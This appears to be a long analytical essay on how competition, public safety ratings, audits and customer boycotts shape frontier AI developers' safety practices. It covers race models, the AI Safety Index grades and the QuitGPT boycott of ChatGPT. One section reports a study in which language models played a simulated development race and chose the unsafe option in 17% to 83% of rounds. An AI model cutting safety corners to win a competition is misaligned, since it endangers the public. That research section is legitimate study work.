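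These models differ mainly in when a player's carelessness endangers that player. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, every player's technology is in use, and a reckless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses. That seems closer to frontier AI, where several companies' models are in use at once. But Polborn's players spend no resources directly on safety, while real developers have to divide staff and computing power between safety and speed, as the firms in the 2026 model do. So I would not infer from any one of these results that a merger between developers, or a new entrant, would make frontier AI safer.

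Competition does increase spending by the downstream firms in Tsoy's supply chain on a different kind of safety, preventing errors that lose them money. The provider's language model might give bad advice, for example, or insult a customer. A firm that reduces such errors spends more than is best for the industry as a whole, because part of its gain is business taken from its rivals.

Competition also reduces profits, so each firm has less to gain from investing. As the number of downstream firms grows, total investment in safety may fall at first. It rises once there are enough of them, because the provider's improvements benefit every firm and the provider can charge them all. The model has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risks, so we can't infer from it how competition between frontier developers affects their precautions against catastrophe.

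Competition already gives developers a reason to provide the safety that buyers value. The race models deal with other precautions, which protect the developer or the public without making the product more attractive. Developers in a close race have reason to divert resources from these precautions to anything that helps them win. A developer far ahead or far behind has less reason, since a little extra speed is unlikely to change the result.

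### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a version of Han's game. Participants were recruited online and played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. The payoffs per round were the 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0 given above. A safe choice moved a company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but participants didn't know when it would end.

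The company in front at the end won 100, and companies tied for first split the prize. Winners then risked losing all they had earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds they had played unsafely. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward a small amount of corner-cutting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A company that also plays safe every round gets 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 59 in total. If it plays unsafe just once, it has only a 10% chance of losing everything, even with the maximum risk at 90%, and otherwise wins the whole prize, so it can expect about 99.

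Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. This may be partly because the reward for a single lapse was large in both groups.

The paper's more striking findings come from unplanned analyses. Participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were roughly 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to play unsafe more often, but this result was less robust, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

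If developers react in the same way, one company's visible lapse could lead others to follow. But the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. Participants also had no customers or staff who might object.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. The table shows how often each model played unsafe in the first five rounds.

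| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

These figures don't rank the models by safety, and they are even weaker evidence about the companies that made them. Pham and colleagues also gave a comprehension test to a small model outside this group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The models in the table may have understood the game better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't show that they did.

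The team also ran races with three to five models and found that adding rivals had no consistent effect. Any effect is hard to isolate in this design because the market stays at 4 per round however many companies share it. When five companies all develop safely, each loses 0.2 per round, so extra rivals also make safe development unprofitable.

### What outsiders would have to change

When the prize in Han's game is large, pressure has to threaten the prize. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators who may catch an unsafe company and slow it down. Suppose they catch it with probability *q* and then stop it completely, and that the risk of disaster is 40%. Ignoring ordinary sales, a company with a safe rival can expect 0.6 × 1.5 × (1 − *q*) of the average prize per round if it is unsafe, and 0.5 if it is safe. Staying safe is the better choice if *q* is above 44%,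 however large the prize is. Customers and campaigners can't stop a developer themselves, but they can press officials to do so, and employees who report unsafe conduct raise *q*.

A smaller penalty can still do some good in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where safety is a matter of degree. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.4. If outsiders impose a penalty of 0.1 for each full unit of safety a team gives up, whether or not it wins, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. But the penalty is measured relative to the value of winning the race, and a tenth of that value could be far more than any boycott has cost a company.

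Outsiders could instead try to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.9, the safety level is 0.33. If all the teams pledge half of the prize to causes they value nearly as much as their own success (an enmity of 0.2), effective enmity falls to 0.5 and safety rises to 0.6. Investors or staff could ask for such a pledge. The obvious weakness is enforcement, since a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to break its word.

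In Polborn's model, persuading the most careful developer to be even more careful only reduces its chance of winning. Outsiders would have to restrain the most reckless developer or make recklessness matter less to who wins. Large customers could make it matter less by dividing their contracts among several developers instead of giving them all to the one with the most powerful model. In the example with five players and α = 30, halving α reduces the probability of catastrophe from 32% to 19%.

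The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more encouraging about what a careful company can achieve. It predicts that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors will slow down too. Outsiders could help by checking whether the firm keeps its commitment, because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise they don't believe. A safety-focused public project or a smaller number of firms could have a similar effect. Limits on computing power might backfire, since additional resources can lead to more spending on safety when there are few firms in the market.

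In Tsoy's model, downstream firms would gain as a group by paying the provider for more safety work, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. Business customers could fix this by bargaining together and offering to pay more for a safer AI model. The provider in Tsoy's model also invests more in safety when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay according to use.

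## Public ratings and the gap between scores and conduct

Customers can't pay more for a safer model, and rivals can't slow down when a competitor does, unless they can tell which developers are careful. Few of them have time to read safety frameworks and long test reports, so several organisations read these documents and publish grades. The grades make developers easier to compare, and compiling them can reveal lapses. But a developer may improve what the graders can see and neglect the rest.

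The main public rating of frontier developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants the index to counter this by putting reputational pressure on companies.

### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, using company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

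Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains that suited their expertise. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could have received an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A+ counts as 4.3, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

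| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F | D |
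| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one passage in the institute's report gives the company a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

The overall grade also depends on giving all six domains equal weight. If we convert the letter grades back to points, Anthropic leads OpenAI by an average of about 0.8 points in current harms, governance and information sharing, but by about 0.1 in risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. On these grades, the two companies are nearly level for a customer mainly worried about catastrophe.

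A more basic weakness is that the institute cannot check what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. For example, it records Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their safety frameworks into practice, but at least Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer. The institute also could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

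The graders aren't neutral about AI either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own activities: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects. Both belong to a domain with ten indicators, so they probably affect the overall score very little, but a company could reasonably object to losing marks for declining to join a rater's campaign.

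### Grades since 2024

The institute published its first edition in late 2024, covering six companies. The table shows the overall grades since then.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
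| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Companies have also become more willing to take part. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the institute that five leading companies had participated in the winter survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He would know if companies had told him this, but he has an interest in the claim, and the article gives no example of a decision the survey changed.

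Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and over the same period some companies retreated on a promise that could be much harder to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. By the summer of 2026 all four had weakened or voided their pledges, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, and its overall grade didn't change. This is possible because the framework also covers many other things, including outside reviews of its risk reports. A company's grade can therefore stay the same even after it gives up the commitment that outsiders cared about most.

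Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves were less dramatic than they sound, because xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek all had a D in the winter. If the grade boundaries were the same then, the four were less than 0.3 points apart. Meta gained at most about 0.3 points, and xAI lost at least that much.

The Future of Life Institute notes real changes at Meta, including a more detailed safety framework and rewards for outsiders who find catastrophic flaws in its models, but Meta had reasons besides the index to make them. Compliance deadlines under American state laws and the European Union's AI Act were approaching, and the institute reports that five companies published or updated frameworks as the deadlines neared. Meta had also changed its leadership.

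The 2026 edition also changed how companies were assessed. It added two indicators under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. xAI received an F in that domain, with reviewers citing reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children. The new indicators and new conduct may each explain part of xAI's fall. The panel also shrank from eight reviewers to seven, one of them new. The figure of eight comes from a news report copied by Longterm Wiki. If one of seven reviewers marks a company a full grade lower than a predecessor would have, the company's score falls by 0.14, which is seven times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+. Changes like these may partly explain why Z.ai's grade went from D to F to D to D-.

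Even if the panel and questions stayed fixed, we couldn't tell from the grades whether companies would have weakened their pledges sooner, later or not at all without an index. The institute grades nearly every leading developer, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare them with.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company, came last the first time it was rated. It publishes many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that the grading scheme was designed for closed models, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Businesses that use Mistral's models decide how to adapt them and can add their own safety controls, which an assessment of Mistral alone doesn't count. Mistral also told Axios that it is a risk in itself to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe.

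Tegmark answered that he had expected more from Mistral because Europe has led on AI safety, and that the company had ignored the survey despite being contacted many times. That fairly answers a complaint about missing evidence, but it doesn't address whether the indicators suit open models.

Some of the criteria don't suit open models well. One is whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have their own copy. But other criteria apply equally to developers of open and closed models. Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish a safety framework. Two years later, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published one. Testing for dangerous capabilities arguably matters more for open models, because a developer can't recall them.

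The three Chinese companies in the index also publish open models and scored badly. This could be because the index is biased against open models or because their developers take fewer precautions. A separate table for open developers, with questions about what they do before release, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Other scorecards

Ratings that measure different things put different companies first. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, created by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University and elsewhere, measures only what companies disclose, for example about their training data or the wages of the people who label it. In the first edition, ten developers averaged 37 out of 100. Six months later, fourteen developers averaged 58 on the same indicators.

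Much of that gain came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. The developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is decent evidence that a rating can elicit disclosure, because the developers disclosed the information through the rating process.

In the 2025 edition the average fell to 40, but the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The leading frontier developers finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. If so, a ranking can push the lowest-scoring companies to improve without making companies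 compete for the top score.

Other trackers compare companies' conduct with their own promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company with a zero could still have good security that it doesn't describe. Most scorecards of this kind have the same ambiguity.

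Under this approach, a company can't easily complain about the standard, because it chose the standard itself. But companies get no credit for careful work they didn't promise, so they may promise less. The approach also takes constant work. Two of the trackers that the Future of Life Institute drew on or cited, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, are projects of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. When the institute listed them in July 2026, he hadn't updated either since September 2025. Companies can change a safety framework at any time, so a tracker that is months behind may not report a change when publicity would matter most.

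A third approach is to test the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published on December 2, describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan. The tracker found large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Tests like these reduce the need to trust a company's description of its own product, but they reveal little about whether the company would delay a dangerous release or protect an employee who reported a problem. The tracker's independence is also limited because Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

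Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI each came first on one of these scorecards, so all three can truthfully advertise a top score. A customer who hears only one of those claims will learn little about how the companies compare.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have better evidence on restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after the change. It found that the cards raised inspection scores, made customers more responsive to hygiene and reduced admissions by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the reduction, so the paper concluded that restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

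The result on illness did not hold up when *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the cards were introduced. The original method showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, even though they had not changed their grading. The earlier result was probably due to the end of the outbreak rather than the cards.

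Inspection scores could therefore rise without clear evidence that fewer people fell ill. Restaurants are also an easier case than AI, because inspectors enter the kitchen, customers see the grade at the door, and hospitals record at least some of the harm. The AI Safety Index has no comparable record of harm for the risks it treats as most serious.

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) is more encouraging. It covers several hundred American companies and the environmental ratings that an agency called KLD produced for socially responsible investors. KLD had greatly expanded its coverage, so many companies received a first rating for reasons unrelated to their own recent conduct, which allowed a comparison that nobody has for AI developers. Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than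 companies with better ratings or none. The response was stronger among companies that could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from improving.

On that evidence, a poor grade should most influence a developer that has an inexpensive fix available and customers or investors who care. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is inexpensive, for example, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so by the summer of 2026. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and we can't tell from KLD's ratings whether a poor grade would make a company do that. Researchers could also track the emissions of the companies KLD rated from year to year, so a company that improved only its public image would not have counted as a success in the study.

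### How rating can shift effort

A rating can make a company less safe even if every published fact is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. When an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

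A developer faces a similar choice. Suppose it has 100 safety staff, of whom *x* run tests that it publishes and *y* work on security that outsiders can't inspect. Additional staff help less and less in either role, so let the total protection be

√*x* + √*y*.

If the developer values both kinds of work equally, it assigns 50 people to each, and total protection is 14.1. Suppose a public rating doubles what the published tests are worth to the developer. The developer then maximises 2√*x* + √*y* by moving 30 people from security to tests, which leaves 80 on tests and 20 on security. The published work improves by about 26%, but total protection falls to 13.4.

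The developer could make up the loss by expanding its safety staff to 111 people, divided in the same proportions, which would bring total protection back to 14.1. In this example, a rating still does good if it persuades the company to expand its safety staff by more than about a ninth. It could also do good without any hiring if the two kinds of work help each other, as when a published test exposes a security flaw. Outsiders rarely see how developers divide their safety staff, so we can't say how often ratings have moved effort this way.

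Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker rewards for what can be measured when something important can't be. A rater can do this by giving little credit for documents alone. The institute's reviewers seem to have done so with Meta. They found its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that prevented a person from criticising it and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Because the reviewers choose their own weights, a company can't calculate exactly which documents would earn it a higher grade, but outsiders also can't fully reconstruct how a grade came about.

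The institute also publishes advice on how each company can raise its score with "relatively modest effort". This makes sense if the easy improvements are useful, but it could equally lead a company to make only those and get a better grade while leaving the harder ones undone.

Companies can also use test results for safety-washing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A company can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The current-harms domain of the AI Safety Index relies partly on benchmarks. The institute's reviewers also weighed documented injuries, which limits the problem, and the institute warns that good benchmark results should count only as a minimum.

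### When punishing a half-truth produces silence

Companies can also choose which facts to reveal. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models a company that may publicise its environmental successes and stay silent about its failures. In the model, a campaign group sometimes audits the company and punishes it if it has hidden something. The company may also not know some of its own results, so outsiders can't assume that it is hiding a failure every time it stays silent.

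A simplified version with AI safety tests shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer ran two tests and its model passed one and failed the other. Outsiders value a pass at 1 and a failure at 0, and when they hear nothing about a test, they assume a 60% chance that the model passed. The developer's options are then worth:

- Publishing both results: 1.
- Publishing only the pass: 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, minus any expected penalty.
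- Publishing nothing: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Without a penalty, the developer publishes only the pass. If auditors have a 20% chance of catching this, a penalty greater than 2 reduces the value of publishing only the pass to less than 1.2. The developer then publishes nothing, so outsiders know less than they would without the penalty.

The outcome changes if outsiders are more suspicious. If they assume only a 30% chance of a pass when the developer publishes nothing, silence is worth 0.6 to the developer and publishing only the pass is worth 1.3 before the penalty. A penalty above 1.5 now leads the developer to publish both results. Punishing selective disclosure therefore works best against companies that outsiders would distrust if they stayed silent, because a developer with a good reputation can more easily choose to publish nothing.

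Something close to this dilemma arose in the 2026 index. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to its internal use of a model, saying that the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI, and no other company, to assess a model's risks before broad internal use. The criticism was justified, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it, but companies that disclosed nothing avoided this criticism. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, which a more guarded company could have declined to disclose.

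Raters could correct this by giving an unanswered question a lower mark than an unflattering answer. Some reviewers did treat silence that way for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in those companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Another remedy, which Lyon and Maxwell suggest, is to encourage companies to adopt management systems that keep them informed about their own performance. A developer known to have run a test can't plausibly claim to have no result.

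### Checking what companies say

A rater working from public documents can't determine whether a company did what it says it did, but an auditor with access to records and staff might. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. When outsiders did test models, being paid by the developer often limited their independence, as at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

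In the earlier reputation model, a patient developer that gains 10 a year from trust will pay at most 3.1 for a safe practice if outsiders have a 5% yearly chance of detecting a lapse. Adding an annual audit that catches 30% of lapses raises the combined chance of detection to 33.5% and the most the developer will pay to 7.5. Even an audit that misses most lapses therefore makes a large difference, provided its findings reach the people whose trust the developer needs.

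Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The institute's panel welcomed the law but warned that such requirements would matter only if officials enforced them rigorously.

In the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to maintain internal controls, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee what the auditors report. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty or penalty, sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test, and doesn't identify the auditors.

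After a meeting at the White House on December 3, the signatories added deadlines to their commitments. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. But a company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor who has little access and reports only to its board. The four layers of control, as National Law Review describes them, don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

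Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as the deadline. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

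Anthropic selected Accenture and will pay it directly, which resembles the normal system in Gujarat more than the reformed one. That doesn't mean that Accenture will report falsely. But the safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, which leaves an auditor more room for generous judgments, so the case for separating auditors from the companies that pay them is probably stronger in AI. The accord's signatories could do this without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors.

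## Pressure from customers, employees and investors

A poor grade or a critical audit affects a developer only if people it depends on act on the information. In early 2026 many users deleted ChatGPT, first over political donations and then over OpenAI's contract with the US military. OpenAI revised the contract within days, but staff, journalists and officials were also involved, so users may not have caused the change alone. Meanwhile, the US government, the most powerful customer in the dispute, was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits.

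### From political donations to a military contract

The boycott began before the contract, after public records showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. A loose coalition of activists responded by founding QuitGPT, which asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. OpenAI said that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves, and Brockman said he was supporting policies that advance American innovation, Everything-PR reports.

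On its website, QuitGPT argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because it was losing money and market share and many of its users were young and progressive. The campaign hoped to "push OpenAI over the edge" and make other chief executives think twice about working with Trump. The campaigners Baron and Diermeier describe, by contrast, demand a specific change and reward the company for making it. OpenAI couldn't take back its president's private donation, so it had little to offer QuitGPT.

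Organisers first claimed 17,000 pledges to cancel. They soon claimed more than 700,000, a figure that nobody had independently verified, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*.

The campaign then gained a second cause. Since July 2025, Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the department be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk, but Amodei refused.

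On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth then said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, announced that OpenAI would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

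### What OpenAI signed and what it changed

OpenAI published key clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's. It also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

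The contract itself was less absolute. It allowed use for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected, and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards compensated for this. It said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, it would operate its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance would be involved. It also said the contract would hold the department to current laws and policies even if these later changed.

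Critics concentrated on surveillance, and on Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced new language. The table compares the published terms.

| Subject | February 28 | March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
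| Autonomous weapons | Barred where existing rules require human control | No change |

The second row matters because location records and browsing histories are for sale. The original wording would have left this data available to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the new ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and begins with "consistent with applicable laws". A lawyer could argue that it still permits collecting Americans' data incidentally, or that it adds little to the law. When Axios reported the change, the two sides had not yet formally signed it.

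### What the boycott figures measure

The most widely quoted numbers come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) reported for the firm, in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday.

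The table shows other changes in the United States, each compared with the day before.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday | −5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's losses were smaller than they look. Its downloads had jumped on Friday, so Saturday's fall left them only about 1% below Thursday's level. Its daily users probably drop every weekend, and by Sunday there were only 2% fewer than in the previous week. Visits to the website fell more, by 17%. Lee doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app, and someone who deletes it may keep a subscription or use ChatGPT in a browser.

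Claude's percentage gains are large partly because it started small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as big. On Monday, March 2, during the boycott, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If daily users were in the same 60-to-1 ratio, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude that day.

The campaign's own totals are even harder to interpret. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that by early March QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling, signing up on its website or just sharing a message on social media. The total soon rose to 2.5 million, which some people repeated as the number who had stopped using ChatGPT. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traces that figure to an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app data. Tom's Guide's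 *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that a later claim of four million rests on the same method.

OpenAI had last reported 900 million weekly users in February, according to The American Bazaar. Even if all 2.5 million people had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users. By September it claimed 1.2 billion users.

A boycott by paying customers could cancel out the revenue from OpenAI's Pentagon deal, reportedly worth up to $200 million, without noticeably reducing total usage. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would lose $200 million if about 830,000 subscribers left for a year. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many subscribers cancelled, or how much future government business the company expected the deal to bring.

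### Whether the switchers stayed

Claude kept some of its new popularity. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT led every day after that, but by a smaller margin than before March. Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

A survey of US adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos avoids the problems of app data. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% on March 3–5, 4.4% on March 13–15 and 4.3% on April 3–5. This suggests that the growth lasted at least a month. But only about 50 to 90 people in each wave used Claude, and the first wave came after the weekend of the deal. The upward trend was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant if corrected for testing ten AI services. Epoch AI didn't ask people why they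 used Claude.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used payment data to follow 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% of them had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. These people had chosen Claude before the boycott began, so the data don't show what happened to those who switched in protest.

Other trends were already helping Claude. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites card data showing that new subscribers rose most steeply between late January and the end of February, and OpenAI's deal came at the very end of that period. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. In the six months to early March, ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell from 57% to 42%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini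 gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Claude's share rose from 1.5% to 4%, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%, although Google had played no part in the contract negotiations.

So the boycott probably sped up Claude's growth. How many people left ChatGPT because of the contract and never came back remains unknown.

### What changed OpenAI's mind

OpenAI revised its contract three days after agreeing to it, before most of the damage to its user numbers. By Sensor Tower's weekly measure, uninstalls peaked on March 9–15, at about 200% above average. The boycott may therefore have influenced the decision less than the quick revision suggests, although OpenAI may have acted on the first weekend's figures and a fear of further losses.

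Users who delete an app also don't tell the company which clause to change. Critics who had read the contract identified the gap for purchased data, and the revision closed it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it became clear over the weekend that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered". Altman explained the change to employees in an internal post, which he later shared publicly, and admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

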